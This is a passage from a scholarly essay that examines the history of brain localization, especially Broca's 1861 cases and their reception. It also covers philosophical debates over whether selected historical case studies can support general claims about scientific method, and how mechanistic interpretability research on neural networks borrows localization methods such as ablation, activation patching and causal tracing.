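- If the damage is always in the same lobe but not in the same convolution, then the brain probably localizes faculties by region.

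To decide among these, physicians had to name the damaged convolutions. Earlier reports usually gave a distance in centimetres from the front of the brain. This was not enough, because three of the frontal convolutions run side by side from front to back, so two lesions several centimetres apart may be in the same one. Broca referred his readers to the work of Gratiolet and Rudolph Wagner for the anatomy, although Gratiolet rejected the theory it was needed to test.

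Leborgne's brain was a difficult case to start with. It had a cavity the size of a hen's egg, and much of the surrounding tissue was soft. It weighed 987 grams, almost 400 grams less than the average for a man of 50. When Broca first showed it to a group of physicians, many objected that the damage was almost entirely behind the frontal lobes. Broca replied that they were underestimating how far back these lobes extend.

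Broca still had to work out where the disease had begun. The third frontal convolution had lost the most tissue, about half of the total, so he thought it was probably the starting point. For ten years Leborgne had lost only his speech. Then his right arm became paralysed, and later his right leg. Broca believed the convolutions do not control movement, so he inferred that the paralysis began when the disease reached the striate body, a structure deeper in the brain, and that the disease had stayed within the frontal lobe for the first ten years.

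Fritsch and Hitzig's experiments of 1870 undermined this last inference. If damage to the cortex can cause paralysis, then the date of Leborgne's paralysis does not show when the disease reached the striate body. The disease may still have begun where Broca thought, but the sequence of symptoms is weaker evidence for this than he believed.

Broca considered it extremely probable that articulate speech depends on the frontal lobes, but only possible that it depends on their second or third convolution. Of the two, he thought the third more likely. He was more confident that the phrenologists were wrong to place speech under a bump on the skull, because Leborgne's damage was much further back than in most of the earlier cases.

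A few months later Broca described a second patient, Lelong, an 84-year-old who could say only five words after a stroke. Broca found the damage in the same place and became more confident. According to *Language and language disorders*, he reported ten more cases in 1863 and summarized his conclusions in 1865.

Both of Broca's 1861 patients had damage on the left, but he did not claim then that the side mattered. In 1865 he argued that articulate speech depends on the left hemisphere in particular. As *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* points out, Marc Dax had suggested a special role for the left hemisphere in the 1830s. Lorch says that writers often date all of Broca's contributions to 1861. Bechtel's sentence comes close to this, since it combines the first case with a conclusion Broca reached four years later.

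### Exceptions to the rule

The published case had more effect than the talk. French medical journals soon printed many reports of similar patients, and by 1864 there were enough for a review article. The response was slower outside France. Lorch found no mention of the Paris discussions in the British press before 1864, although British writers often reported Broca's other research.

Some of the new cases contradicted Broca. In 1863 Jules Parrot reported a patient whose third frontal convolution had completely atrophied, along with the insula (a part of the cortex hidden in the fold beside it), but who kept his intelligence and speech. The title of Parrot's report does not give the side of the damage. This hardly mattered in 1863, when the case looked like a direct counterexample, but after 1865 the case would have counted against Broca only if the damage was on the left.

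Physicians could have settled the question by counting cases, but they disagreed about what to count. In August 1868, at the meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Norwich, the local physician Frederick Bateman reported 75 cases of lost speech, 27 of them with autopsies. The autopsies found damage only outside the front lobes in 13 cases and no damage in 5. Bateman counted 22 of the 27 cases against Broca's theory and 5 in favour. The other 4 cases against it presumably had damage in the front lobes that missed Broca's convolution.

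Broca, who was present, replied that exceptions were rare. He said that in patients with a damaged insula and an intact third convolution, the disease had cut the convolution off from the striate body, so it could no longer function. This explanation is anatomically reasonable, since a part can't contribute much if nothing connects it to the rest of the system. But it also meant that damage outside the convolution could count in favour of the theory, which made the theory harder to refute.

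Lorch (2008), in *The Merest Logomachy*, searched the British medical and scientific press for reports of this discussion and found that almost all opinions were against Broca. The editor of the *Lancet*, one of the more favorable journals, praised Broca's replies and said the subject was still open. In 1870 Bateman in Britain and T. W. Fisher in the United States each published a critical review of the cases so far, and neither found the evidence for Broca's localization convincing.

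### A debate that probably never took place

Later writers remembered the Norwich meeting as a victory for Broca over John Hughlings Jackson, an English neurologist who also studied loss of speech. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein wrote in 1953 that the audience supported Broca enthusiastically and was indifferent to Jackson. He called the meeting a "personal triumph" for Broca and said that Broca's basic idea dominated research from then on. Even Young repeated the story in his history of localization, though he wrote only that the two men were "reputed" to have clashed.

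Lorch found no evidence of such a debate. Jackson gave his paper on Monday and Broca on Tuesday. The journals named many of the people who spoke after Broca, but not Jackson. Bateman, who had helped organize the meeting and was there throughout, said six months later that it would be interesting to know whether Jackson still supported Broca's views. He would hardly have needed to ask if he had watched them argue. Robert Joynt had already concluded in 1982 that there was no public confrontation, though he allowed that the two might have talked in the corridors.

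They did disagree, however. Jackson had written in 1866 that the so-called faculty of language does not exist. In Norwich he would not place language in any one small area of the brain, and he divided it into intellectual language, which states propositions, and emotional language, which expresses feelings. Brain damage usually affects only intellectual language, so a patient who can't talk at will may still swear when angry, as Leborgne did. Jackson suggested that such outbursts come from the undamaged right side of the brain.

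The legend of Broca's immediate success is persistent enough to mislead even specialists. In the same 2008 paper, Lorch wrote that Broca's 1861 talk had caught the audience's imagination. She dropped this claim in 2011, after going through the proceedings.

By the time Broca died in 1880, his view was well established. The physiologist David Ferrier wrote in the late 1870s that "thousands of other cases" had confirmed it. More cases were probably not the only reason for its acceptance, since there were already many in 1870, when the two reviewers remained unconvinced. In between, Fritsch and Hitzig, and then Ferrier, had localized the control of movement in the cortex, which made it easier to believe that another area might control speech.

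*The Long View of Language Localization* (Lorch, 2019) quotes a student's notes on lectures that the London neurologist Henry Charlton Bastian gave in the early 1880s. According to the notes, typical cases "abundantly confirmed" Broca's localization, but damage elsewhere could have the same effect as damage to Broca's area. *Aphasia* (1907), an article in *The Hospital*, called the localization of speech one of the best-established facts about diseases of the nervous system and traced it to 1861. Pierre Marie, a neurologist at Leborgne's old hospital, had prompted the article by trying to overthrow that localization.

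### Scanning the two brains

Broca wanted to preserve the brains for the museum, so he never cut them open. He knew that Leborgne's damage went below the surface but not how far. Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues (2007), in *Paul Broca's historic cases*, found out by scanning both brains with magnetic resonance imaging.

Leborgne's left hemisphere was up to half the width of the right in places. The disease had destroyed the whole insula and the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a long bundle of fibres that connects the front and back of the brain. On the surface, the worst damage was in the middle third of the third frontal convolution. The back third, which researchers now call Broca's area, was abnormal but less badly damaged.

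Lelong's damage was much smaller. His stroke had affected only the rear part of what is now called Broca's area. His insula had shrunk, like much of his brain, but had no lesion. But he did have small lesions in the same bundle of fibres as Leborgne.

People with damage only to Broca's area usually recover. They may be mute or have distorted speech for a few weeks, but they do not lose their speech permanently. Dronkers and colleagues therefore think damage to the fibres may have contributed to both patients' lasting loss of speech. The two cases can't confirm this, because both men had damage to the convolution as well as the fibres.

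The scans revise the anatomy more than they undermine Broca's own claim. He had written of the rear half of the convolution, a larger region than the one now named after him, and both lesions extend into it. Dronkers and colleagues say their results do not detract from his discovery, and *Broca's aphasiacs* (2009) describes modern imaging as having partly vindicated him. Later patients also provide better evidence. Some research had suggested that damage to the front of the insula best predicted impaired speech movements, but Richardson, Fillmore and colleagues (2012) found that, in people with long-standing strokes, damage to the left inferior prefrontal cortex, the region Broca made famous, predicted the impairment more accurately.

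### Was Broca's later influence enough?

Broca tested the link between lost speech and frontal damage more exactly than his predecessors had. He obtained a prediction before his patient Leborgne died, analysed what Leborgne could still do, and tried to identify the convolution where the damage began. Others had already proposed the link and used autopsies as evidence. Bouillaud had been collecting cases for decades, and Auburtin had described one of his own to the society eight weeks before Broca presented Leborgne's.

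Broca did not set out to study language. According to *A key text in the history of acquired language disorders*, just over three per cent of his nearly 530 publications concern disorders of speech and language. Lorch goes further, saying that Broca's observations in 1861 came from a context that had nothing to do with the language faculty as such. That describes the quarrel about skulls well, but not the August paper, in which Broca spends several pages on what the faculty of language is.

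These corrections do not change the basic observation that two men who had permanently lost most of their speech had damage in the same general region of the left frontal lobe. That alone does not show what the region does, or that it works independently of other regions.

The case was so influential later that what the society thought in April 1861 may seem to make little difference. Lorch agrees that it was influential and calls Broca a catalyst. Bouillaud recognized its influence as early as 1865, when he called Broca the St Paul of the new doctrine. Nina Dronkers, who led the scanning study, says in an interview for BrainFacts' *Struggling to Speak* that the two cases helped launch the idea that brain regions support specific functions such as language.

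This reply supports the claim that Broca helped make localization central to brain science, but it doesn't help a philosopher who uses the case to show that one well-documented patient can quickly persuade scientists to abandon a theory. Persuading them took more than a decade and required many other patients as well as experiments on animals. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* suggests that scientists may also have accepted Broca's claims partly because they wanted to reduce the influence of phrenology, and his rejection of its bumps would have suited them. Bechtel's sentence about Flourens avoids most of this difficulty because it credits Broca, Fritsch and Hitzig, and Munk together, and Munk's work came twenty years after Leborgne's autopsy.

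## Can selected historical cases support a general lesson about method?

Even if Bechtel and Richardson corrected every detail that historians describe differently, they would still be basing a general claim about how scientists work on a few episodes they chose themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether episodes chosen this way can support such a claim.

### Pitt's dilemma

The best-known argument that they can't comes from Joseph Pitt (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies*. It has four steps:

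1. A philosopher who uses a case study either starts with a thesis and looks for a case, or starts with a case and looks for a thesis.
2. A philosopher who starts with a thesis may have picked or described the case to fit it, so the fit is not clearly evidence for the thesis.
3. A philosopher who starts with a case has only that one, or perhaps two or three, and it is unreasonable to generalize from so few.
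4. Either way, the case study gives the general thesis no clear support.

Step 2 is a problem of selection and step 3 a problem of generalization. Pitt takes step 1 for granted. He says readers can't rule out that philosophers distort their cases, not that philosophers always do. He concludes that even very good case studies at best aid thinking, and at worst give the false impression that history supports the philosopher's view.

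Pitt would prefer much longer studies that follow a set of shared concerns from beginning to end, such as the concerns that linked Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo. But he sees two difficulties with these studies too. First, the philosopher has to choose a context, and Pitt lists sixteen for Galileo, from the Renaissance to Galileo's struggle to support his family. Second, concepts change. Looking at Jupiter's moons through a telescope, as Galileo did, is very different from using a space probe to measure one of those moons, encode the result and send it to Earth. We call both "observation", but Pitt doubts that we can learn from Galileo's case what the word means now.

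Pitt doesn't mention *Discovering Complexity*, but his argument applies to it. Bechtel and Richardson present their heuristics before their cases, so a reader can't tell how far the heuristics guided the choice of cases. Their lesson also requires "localization" to mean much the same thing when Gall assigns the love of offspring to an organ and when a biochemist assigns a reaction to an enzyme.

### Replies to the dilemma

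In *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, Richard Burian replies mainly to the problem of generalization. He agrees that even a few hundred cases would not support a theory of science as a whole, because science is too varied. But he thinks philosophers can do without such a theory. They can look for standards that hold within one area of research, and accept that these may turn out to be wrong. He recommends looking for these standards in groups of cases, either by following one problem over time or by comparing how different laboratories approached it.

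One of Burian's examples is Jean Brachet's research on nucleic acids. When Brachet began in the late 1920s, most biologists thought that RNA belonged to plants and DNA to animals, and he had no theory of where in a cell to look for either. He kept adopting new techniques, including one that used an enzyme to break down RNA and leave DNA intact. By 1952 he had strong evidence that DNA occurs only in the nucleus, that most RNA lies outside it, and that proteins seem to form on particles called ribosomes. Philosophers had mostly discussed experiments that test or support a hypothesis, or choose between several. Brachet's experiments did little of this until late in his research, and Burian calls them exploratory.

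A single well-described case is enough to show that a kind of experiment exists and that philosophers have overlooked it. Generalization becomes a problem only when someone makes a claim about how common or typical that kind of experiment is. Bechtel and Richardson's cases can therefore show that some scientists have explained systems by decomposition and localization, but they are much weaker evidence that scientists often start with these strategies.

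McAllister (2018), in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science*, distinguishes quantitative from qualitative tests of philosophical models and argues that many writers have misapplied the case-study method. He considers quantitative methods more effective for testing scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories are at least approximately true. Testing a claim about what scientists often do also seems to require counting cases.

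Burian says less about selection. He calls biased samples an unavoidable risk, though he thinks we can detect some of our failures.

Scholl and Räz, in *Towards a Methodology for Integrated History and Philosophy of Science*, address both problems. To reduce selection bias, they ask philosophers to state why they chose a case. It may be a hard case, which the thesis should have trouble explaining, so success there is stronger evidence for the thesis. It may be a paradigm case, which researchers already accept as typical, much as biologists accept a model organism. Or it may be a big case, an important achievement that may not be typical. They would also like a database from which philosophers could draw cases at random, but no suitable one exists.

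Whether a case is a hard test depends on the thesis. Gall is an easy case for the claim that scientists localize functions, because localization was his doctrine. Flourens is a harder case because he opposed Gall, yet he also assigned functions to several parts of the brain. By classifying Flourens with those who rejected mechanism, Bechtel and Richardson may have given up some of their best evidence.

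Scholl and Räz advise philosophers to ask where a thesis applies and revise it as they go, rather than extend it to all of science because one case fits or abandon it because one case doesn't. Their example starts from Michael Weisberg's distinction between scientists who study the world indirectly, through a model, and scientists who represent it directly. The mathematician Vito Volterra made a similar distinction in his writings on predators and prey. But Charles Darwin, one of Weisberg's two examples of direct representation, could not watch coral atolls form over centuries and had to work out their formation from a mental model. The other example, Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, did not seem to fit either. Scholl and Räz therefore moved Darwin to the modelling category, added a category for causal inference from experiments, and suggested dropping direct representation unless someone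 finds an instance of it.

But if philosophers may narrow a thesis whenever a case doesn't fit, no case can refute it. Dropping categories that fit no case helps somewhat, but not with a thesis as flexible as Bechtel and Richardson's, which will always fit some case.

In *Beyond case studies*, Hasok Chang rejects Pitt's framing of the problem and replaces the contrast between general theses and particular cases with one between abstract ideas and concrete episodes. Nobody can describe even one episode without abstract ideas such as measurement or explanation. This partly answers the problem of selection, because a philosophical idea in a historical account is then not automatically a distortion. Chang avoids the problem of generalization by using episodes to develop new concepts instead.

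Chang's own example is the thermometer. Scientists wanted to know whether mercury expands evenly with temperature, but they had no thermometer they knew to be correct. Their approach puzzled Chang until he came up with the idea of "epistemic iteration", in which people start by trusting an untested method and then use its results to correct it. Extinct's *Doing History & Philosophy of Science like Paleontology* (2017) similarly argues that philosophers make conceptual tools and use case studies to develop them and find out what they are good for.

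Chang adds that an abstraction becomes general only when people have applied it widely. So the number of cases matters again to anyone who wants to say how scientists usually work. In his view, "direct localization" and "integrated system" could be useful concepts even if most research never went from one to the other, but Bechtel and Richardson want to claim more than that the concepts are useful.

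### When historians disagree about a case

Philosophers who use a case also have to decide what to do when historians give conflicting accounts of it. In *Narrative and Evidence*, Kinzel argues that historians' theoretical assumptions affect which events they include, how much weight they give them, and even what they count as a single event. Their accounts can still serve as evidence, because the sources can conflict with the story a historian expected to tell. Kinzel thinks a case study can give philosophers new information and force them to revise their beliefs, and can therefore make a claim somewhat more plausible, to a degree that depends on how general the claim is.

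But she doubts that case studies can decide between rival philosophies. Her example is the dispute between Cantor and Shapin over phrenology in Edinburgh. Both used a wide range of sources and told consistent stories, so neither account is better by ordinary standards of scholarship. One might be better by stricter standards, but each historian's standards are based partly on his own view. Cantor wanted Shapin to explain how social conditions enter people's beliefs, which presupposes that the two are separate. Shapin complained that Cantor's account was incomplete because it left out the social conditions.

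Bolinska and Martin (2019), in *Negotiating History*, reply that historians can argue about standards too, and that every kind of research has to deal with bias. They think a more distinctive problem is that history could have gone differently, so an outcome may have had nothing to do with the method a philosopher wants to study. They propose looking for "canonical" cases. A case is canonical for a question if the factors the question is about give a reasonably complete causal account of the outcome. To show this, a philosopher has to argue that the factors helped cause the outcome, that they could plausibly have been different, and that the outcome would then have changed.

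The solar eclipse of 1919 shows how a case can become more useful to philosophers, or less, as historians revise it. Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson reported that the sun bends starlight as Einstein had predicted. In 1980 John Earman and Clark Glymour reanalysed the results and concluded that the astronomers had thrown out a good part of their data. Other writers suggested that Eddington, a pacifist, wanted to restore scientific ties with Germany after the war. If so, we can't learn much from the episode about how evidence supports theories. But Daniel Kennefick later studied how the instruments had behaved and found that the astronomers had good reasons to discard those data.

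Buchner's discovery of cell-free fermentation would fail Bolinska and Martin's test as an example of localization, because he wasn't looking for an enzyme when he added sugar to the yeast juice. His later decision to attribute fermentation to a single enzyme might pass. Bolinska and Martin (2021) later examined how earlier choices of cases affect which ones philosophers treat as canonical, and suggested principles for choosing cases better.

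Bolinska and Martin also recommend assuming that scientists broadly followed the accepted methods of their time unless someone can show otherwise. The assumption is fair to Eddington, but a philosopher who makes it about every episode will find rational method in some episodes where there was none.

### An invented example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this kind of bias matters. All the numbers here are invented.

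Suppose a reader gives even odds, or 1 to 1, that some lesson is true, for example that scientists usually begin with a single-part explanation. Suppose also that an episode has a 0.8 probability of fitting the lesson if the lesson is true, and a 0.4 probability if it is false, since some episodes would fit by coincidence.

An episode that fits is therefore twice as likely if the lesson is true (0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2). Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, the reader should multiply the odds by 2 for each such episode. If four independent episodes all fit, the calculation is:

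1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 are the same as a probability of 16/17, or about 94 percent.

Now suppose that the author would have told half of all episodes as fitting the lesson whatever happened in them, and reports the other half accurately. The probability that an episode appears to fit is now:

- if the lesson is true, (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9
- if the lesson is false, (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7

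Each episode that appears to fit now multiplies the odds by only 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. Four of them raise the odds to about 2.73 to 1, a probability of 2.73/3.73, or about 73 percent. The author would need eleven such episodes to get back to 94 percent.

Selection can weaken the evidence even more. Suppose the author reports everything accurately but looks through twenty episodes and publishes four that fit the lesson. Even if the lesson is false, the author has about a 98 percent chance of finding at least four that fit. A reader who knows how the cases were selected learns almost nothing from them, and should still put the probability that the lesson is true at about 50 percent.

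The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. If all four would fit or fail together, they count as one episode, and the probability rises only to 67 percent. Bechtel and Richardson's brain cases are not fully independent, since Flourens addressed some of the same questions as Gall, and Broca knew the work of both.

Nobody knows the real numbers for *Discovering Complexity*. But the example gives a reason to value notebooks and minutes even when they change only small details. An author who has to account for them can make fewer episodes fit the general lesson regardless of what happened.

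### Bechtel and Richardson's defence

Bechtel and Richardson knew about the problem of selection eight years before Pitt's paper. In *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, they warn that philosophers who pick cases to support a favourite theme are only "proof-texting", like preachers who quote isolated verses to back up a doctrine. They also mention that Kevin Kelly and Clark Glymour had mocked the use of historical cases as a "retreat to history". In *Getting to the Truth Through Conceptual Revolutions* (1990), Kelly and Glymour discuss a common argument against setting general norms for science. The argument is that scientific method means choosing among theories on the evidence, but in a conceptual revolution even what counts as observable may depend on the theory. A philosopher who accepted this might give up on norms and just describe what scientists have done, which is presumably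 the retreat Kelly and Glymour had in mind.

Bechtel and Richardson reply that they embrace history but still want to assess how good scientists' strategies are. To guard against proof-texting (selecting cases to fit a conclusion already held), they use heuristics that are plausible on psychological grounds, so the historical cases don't have to establish that the heuristics exist.

Their model for this is Solomon (1992), *Scientific Rationality and Human Reasoning*, a paper on how geologists came to accept that continents move. Experiments by Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and their collaborators had shown that people give too much weight to salient evidence, meaning evidence that is vivid or comes from personal experience. For example, a friend's story about her unreliable car may count for more than a table of repair records. As Bechtel and Richardson describe the paper, Miriam Solomon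 used salience to explain why geologists who had seen the rocks and wildlife of the southern hemisphere were more likely to accept continental drift than those who worked mainly on northern data, even though all of them had access to the same data. She did not need the geologists' case to prove that salience affects people, because the experiments had already shown it.

Bechtel and Richardson then admit that their own heuristic lacks "the kind of systematic and detailed experimental support" that salience has. This is a serious admission because two pages earlier they wrote that their strategies are "robustly represented in human cognition" and that this makes the case for their reality. They also said that if the strategies were not common, critics might dismiss their descriptions as made up after the fact. By their own standard, then, they have only partly answered that criticism.

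Bechtel and Richardson have good psychological grounds for the general claim that scientists must use some simplifying assumptions. But it doesn't follow that scientists use decomposition and localization, and still less that they go from one part to a linear model and then to an integrated system. Bechtel and Richardson come closest to supporting these specific claims when they say that people tend to trace operations one step at a time. This would explain a preference for linear models, and it fits how biochemists usually drew fermentation.

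In the invented example, independent evidence from psychology would change the reader's starting odds. If experiments had already made the lesson four times as likely to be true as false, a probability of 80 percent, the four unreliable cases would raise that probability to about 92 percent. Without such experiments, the reader has to start closer to even odds and ends up closer to 73 percent. The cases are equally weak evidence in both calculations, so psychological support can compensate for their bias but can't correct it.

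Even Solomon's argument depends on history for one important step. According to her abstract, she uses the geological example to argue that such heuristics also play a crucial role in scientific decisions. Experiments on general reasoning don't show this, so some of the evidence has to come from the geologists. Their case is fairly good evidence because Solomon could compare two groups who differed in what they had seen. But geologists who had worked in the south may also have understood the southern evidence better, in which case expertise would explain part of the difference between the groups.

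In *The Devil is in the (historical) details* (2008), the historian Naomi Oreskes objected to Solomon's later use of the same episode in *Social Empiricism*. She criticized Solomon's book for ignoring a large body of historical work and for proposing a standard of proper consensus that arguably no theory has ever met, including plate tectonics. These objections concern the book's claims about consensus and don't refute the explanation by salience, but they show that a philosopher who draws on good psychology can still be challenged on the history.

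### Idealization and the null hypothesis

Another part of the defence, the appeal to idealization, doesn't depend on experiments. Bechtel and Richardson accept that a full account would include the personal and social circumstances their model leaves out. For example, Galileo's skill at grinding lenses affected the fate of his theory, and the French wine industry gave Pasteur opportunities for research. They therefore treat their heuristics as a kind of null hypothesis, a set of expectations about how research would go if the heuristics were the main influence. Where events depart from these expectations, a historian should look for other influences.

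This is a sensible way to use a simplified model. A physicist who predicts a ball's path while ignoring air resistance can learn about air resistance from how the actual path differs. Bechtel and Richardson also rightly reject Larry Laudan's view that we need social explanations only for decisions that were not otherwise reasonable, because values can influence reasonable decisions too.

But a physicist knows from other experiments how a ball falls without air, and Bechtel and Richardson have no comparable evidence about how scientists would reason without social influences. They also use "null hypothesis" in an unusual way. In statistics, a large enough departure from a null hypothesis is a reason to reject it. Bechtel and Richardson treat departures as signs of other influences, and they set no limit on how many there can be before the heuristics themselves are in doubt. If episodes that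 fit the heuristics support them, and episodes that don't fit only reveal other influences, no episode can count against the heuristics.

Bechtel and Richardson could deal with the problems of selection and generalization together by saying in advance what their heuristics rule out. For instance, they could predict that investigators will rarely propose feedback before anyone has tried a simpler explanation. Historians could then look for exceptions in fields that Bechtel and Richardson did not choose. This would test the heuristics even without laboratory experiments.

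### From describing a strategy to recommending it

If such a test succeeded, it would show that scientists often begin with decomposition and localization, but not that they should. Bechtel and Richardson themselves say that nobody can decide what is right just by noting what people do. They propose to evaluate strategies by finding out where each succeeds and fails.

This requires cases in which people tried different strategies on the same problem. One of Bolinska and Martin's examples is the discovery of DNA's structure. James Watson and Francis Crick built models from the known components, while Rosalind Franklin tried to derive the structure from X-ray photographs. Bolinska has argued that, given the evidence available at the time, model-building was the more promising strategy. An earlier race to find the structure of protein ended the same way, when Linus Pauling built models and beat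 three researchers who relied on X-ray photographs. Two races are a small sample, however, and Watson had also seen one of Franklin's photographs. Historians would also have to ask how much Franklin's poor relations with her colleague Maurice Wilkins, and the barriers facing women in science, slowed her down.

*Discovering Complexity* has fewer comparisons of this kind. The Flourens case isn't one, since he localized functions too. Fermentation research comes closer, but the chemists who modelled the whole process and those who studied single reactions needed each other's results. Their success is better evidence for combining the two strategies than for preferring either.

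## What do researchers on neural networks take from the history of localization?

A trained neural network is much easier to experiment on than a yeast cell or a brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can measure everything inside a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like. Researchers still usually don't know how the network performs a given task, because nobody designed the solution it learned in training. So they turn to decomposition and localization, much as physiologists and biochemists did.

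### Disabling a part or replacing its activity

A language model predicts how a text continues. Most current models are transformers, which process the text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word's information separately. The numbers these parts produce for a particular text are called activations. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same from text to text.

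Researchers ablate part of a network by setting its activation to zero or another uninformative value, then see how the output changes. The result can mislead them, as similar experiments on animals can. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which later parts of a model partly made up for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varied with the input. It compares this with work on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but a finch with permanent damage there soon sings again. The sudden loss seems to disturb other regions that the song depends on, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the silenced region does.

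Researchers can also replace an activation instead of removing it, a method usually called activation patching. They run the model on two inputs and copy one part's activation from the first run into the second. If the output moves towards the answer from the first run, that part was carrying relevant information.

Causal tracing is a version of this for facts, and it takes three runs. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with a sentence that begins "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the normal run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second run, the researchers add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. In the third, they repeat the noisy run but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If this raised the probability to 0.4, say, it would have recovered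 (0.4 − 0.001) ÷ (0.923 − 0.001), or about 43 percent, of the lost probability.

### Borrowed vocabulary

Few papers on neural networks seem to retell any of Bechtel and Richardson's episodes in detail. Papers that cite *Discovering Complexity* mostly use its terms.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make the fullest use of Bechtel and Richardson's book. They cite the 1993 edition for decomposition and localization, and recommend that AI researchers adopt both from the life sciences. Their example is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron in the first five layers and sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to. They then followed the connections back from the neurons that seemed to detect curves. To check that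 these neurons weren't just recognizing certain curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

The original circuit has more than 50,000 weights, but its organization is simple. Early neurons detect short edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, this is a complex localization.

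In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) cites the 2010 reissue for the same two heuristics. One of his examples is face recognition, which a network may divide into recognizing ears, eyes and noses.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, cite later papers by Bechtel but not his book with Richardson. They question the assumption that each network has one true decomposition. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-describe a model's activations as simpler features. Depending on the settings, one broad feature may split into several narrow ones, and nothing in the method determines which version is right. Many researchers treat this as a defect. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organisms at several levels without calling one of them the real one, and that the best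 decomposition of a network may likewise depend on the aim, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception.

In their philosophy of interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on general accounts of scientific explanation rather than the history of localization. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer, so getting the outputs right is not enough. They also argue that there is a unique ideal explanation researchers should aim for, which is hard to reconcile with Williams and colleagues' pluralism.

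### Warnings from neuroscience

Some researchers use history as a warning, but they generally choose more recent episodes than Gall or Broca. "A Historical Warning", a section in Hu and colleagues' paper, begins with the discovery of single neurons that respond to particular things, such as faces. In the 1960s and 1970s, some neuroscientists proposed that the brain represents objects with such cells. Later researchers found that much of the information is spread over many cells, and began to study how the activity of whole populations changes over time. Damaging or stimulating face-selective regions showed that they contribute to recognizing faces, but did not show what they compute.

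According to Hu and colleagues, research on image networks went the same way. Researchers first found units that responded to recognizable objects. They then learned that a unit's selectivity is a weak indicator of its importance to the network's task, although interventions showed that some of these units do have a function. Hu and colleagues conclude that a part can be interpretable without being a mechanism. They tell the history in two paragraphs and use it to support a set of principles, which they also illustrate with current experiments.

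*From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) makes a similar comparison with the debate over "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that would each stand for one person or thing. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) draws on present-day brain research to warn that a region may be active during a task without helping to perform it.

Researchers on neural networks hardly mention phrenology. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on the concept of representation, cites *After Phrenology*, but that book is about how the brain reuses its parts.

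Broca appears a little more often. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) includes his August 1861 paper in its references. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) cites his work from the same year for the claim that matching brain damage to symptoms has been "the gold standard" for more than a century. It argues that interpretability researchers have no external standard for telling essential computations from dispensable ones, and that stroke patients could provide one. The paper uses Broca to lend authority to a method, but that authority came later than the citation suggests, since reviewers still doubted his evidence in 1870.

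Other researchers borrow a technique without discussing its history. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applies "localizer" tests from brain imaging to language models. Neuroscientists find the regions that people use to think about other minds by comparing brain activity during stories about someone's false belief with activity during stories about a misleading photograph. The same kind of comparison can identify parts of a model.

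### Predictions about the field

Kästner and Crook also use history to argue that interpretability can succeed. They consider the objection that people may lack the concepts to describe what a network has learned. They reply that "the entire history of the life sciences" shows how well people can describe unfamiliar and complex systems, and they cite Bechtel and Richardson. Rabiza similarly argues that mechanistic explanation has worked in biology and neuroscience, so there is no reason in principle it should not work for networks.

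These are predictions of success, not of a sequence of stages, and they depend on biology's overall record more than on any one episode. Kästner and Crook admit that neuroscientists still don't understand the brain after decades of work. They expect networks to be easier for reasons that don't come from history: researchers know the weights and training data, can do any experiment they like, and can design networks that are easier to study.

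Hu and colleagues come closer to describing a sequence, since they find that two fields moved from studying single units to studying larger patterns of activity. They draw a lesson about evidence from this parallel but do not predict what interpretability researchers will find next.

### Does finding a fact show where to change it?

Researchers have also tested localization in networks directly, without referring to nineteenth-century science. The best-known result concerns model editing, which means changing a trained model's weights so that it answers a particular question differently.

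In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to study how language models recall facts, and found the largest average effects in fairly early MLP layers. They therefore designed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such layer. The method worked very well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

Hase and colleagues checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at various layers and then used ROME at the same layers to insert a false answer. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

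(probability after − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

The correlation between tracing effects and editing scores was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and close to zero at most other layers. If editing worked best where a fact is stored, scores would be higher where tracing effects are larger. The edited layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent. Edits at the usual layers worked even for the many facts that seemed to be stored elsewhere.

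ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation in its score probably comes from that layer, and little was left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5 percent on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in an artificial task that used the same noisy input as causal tracing.

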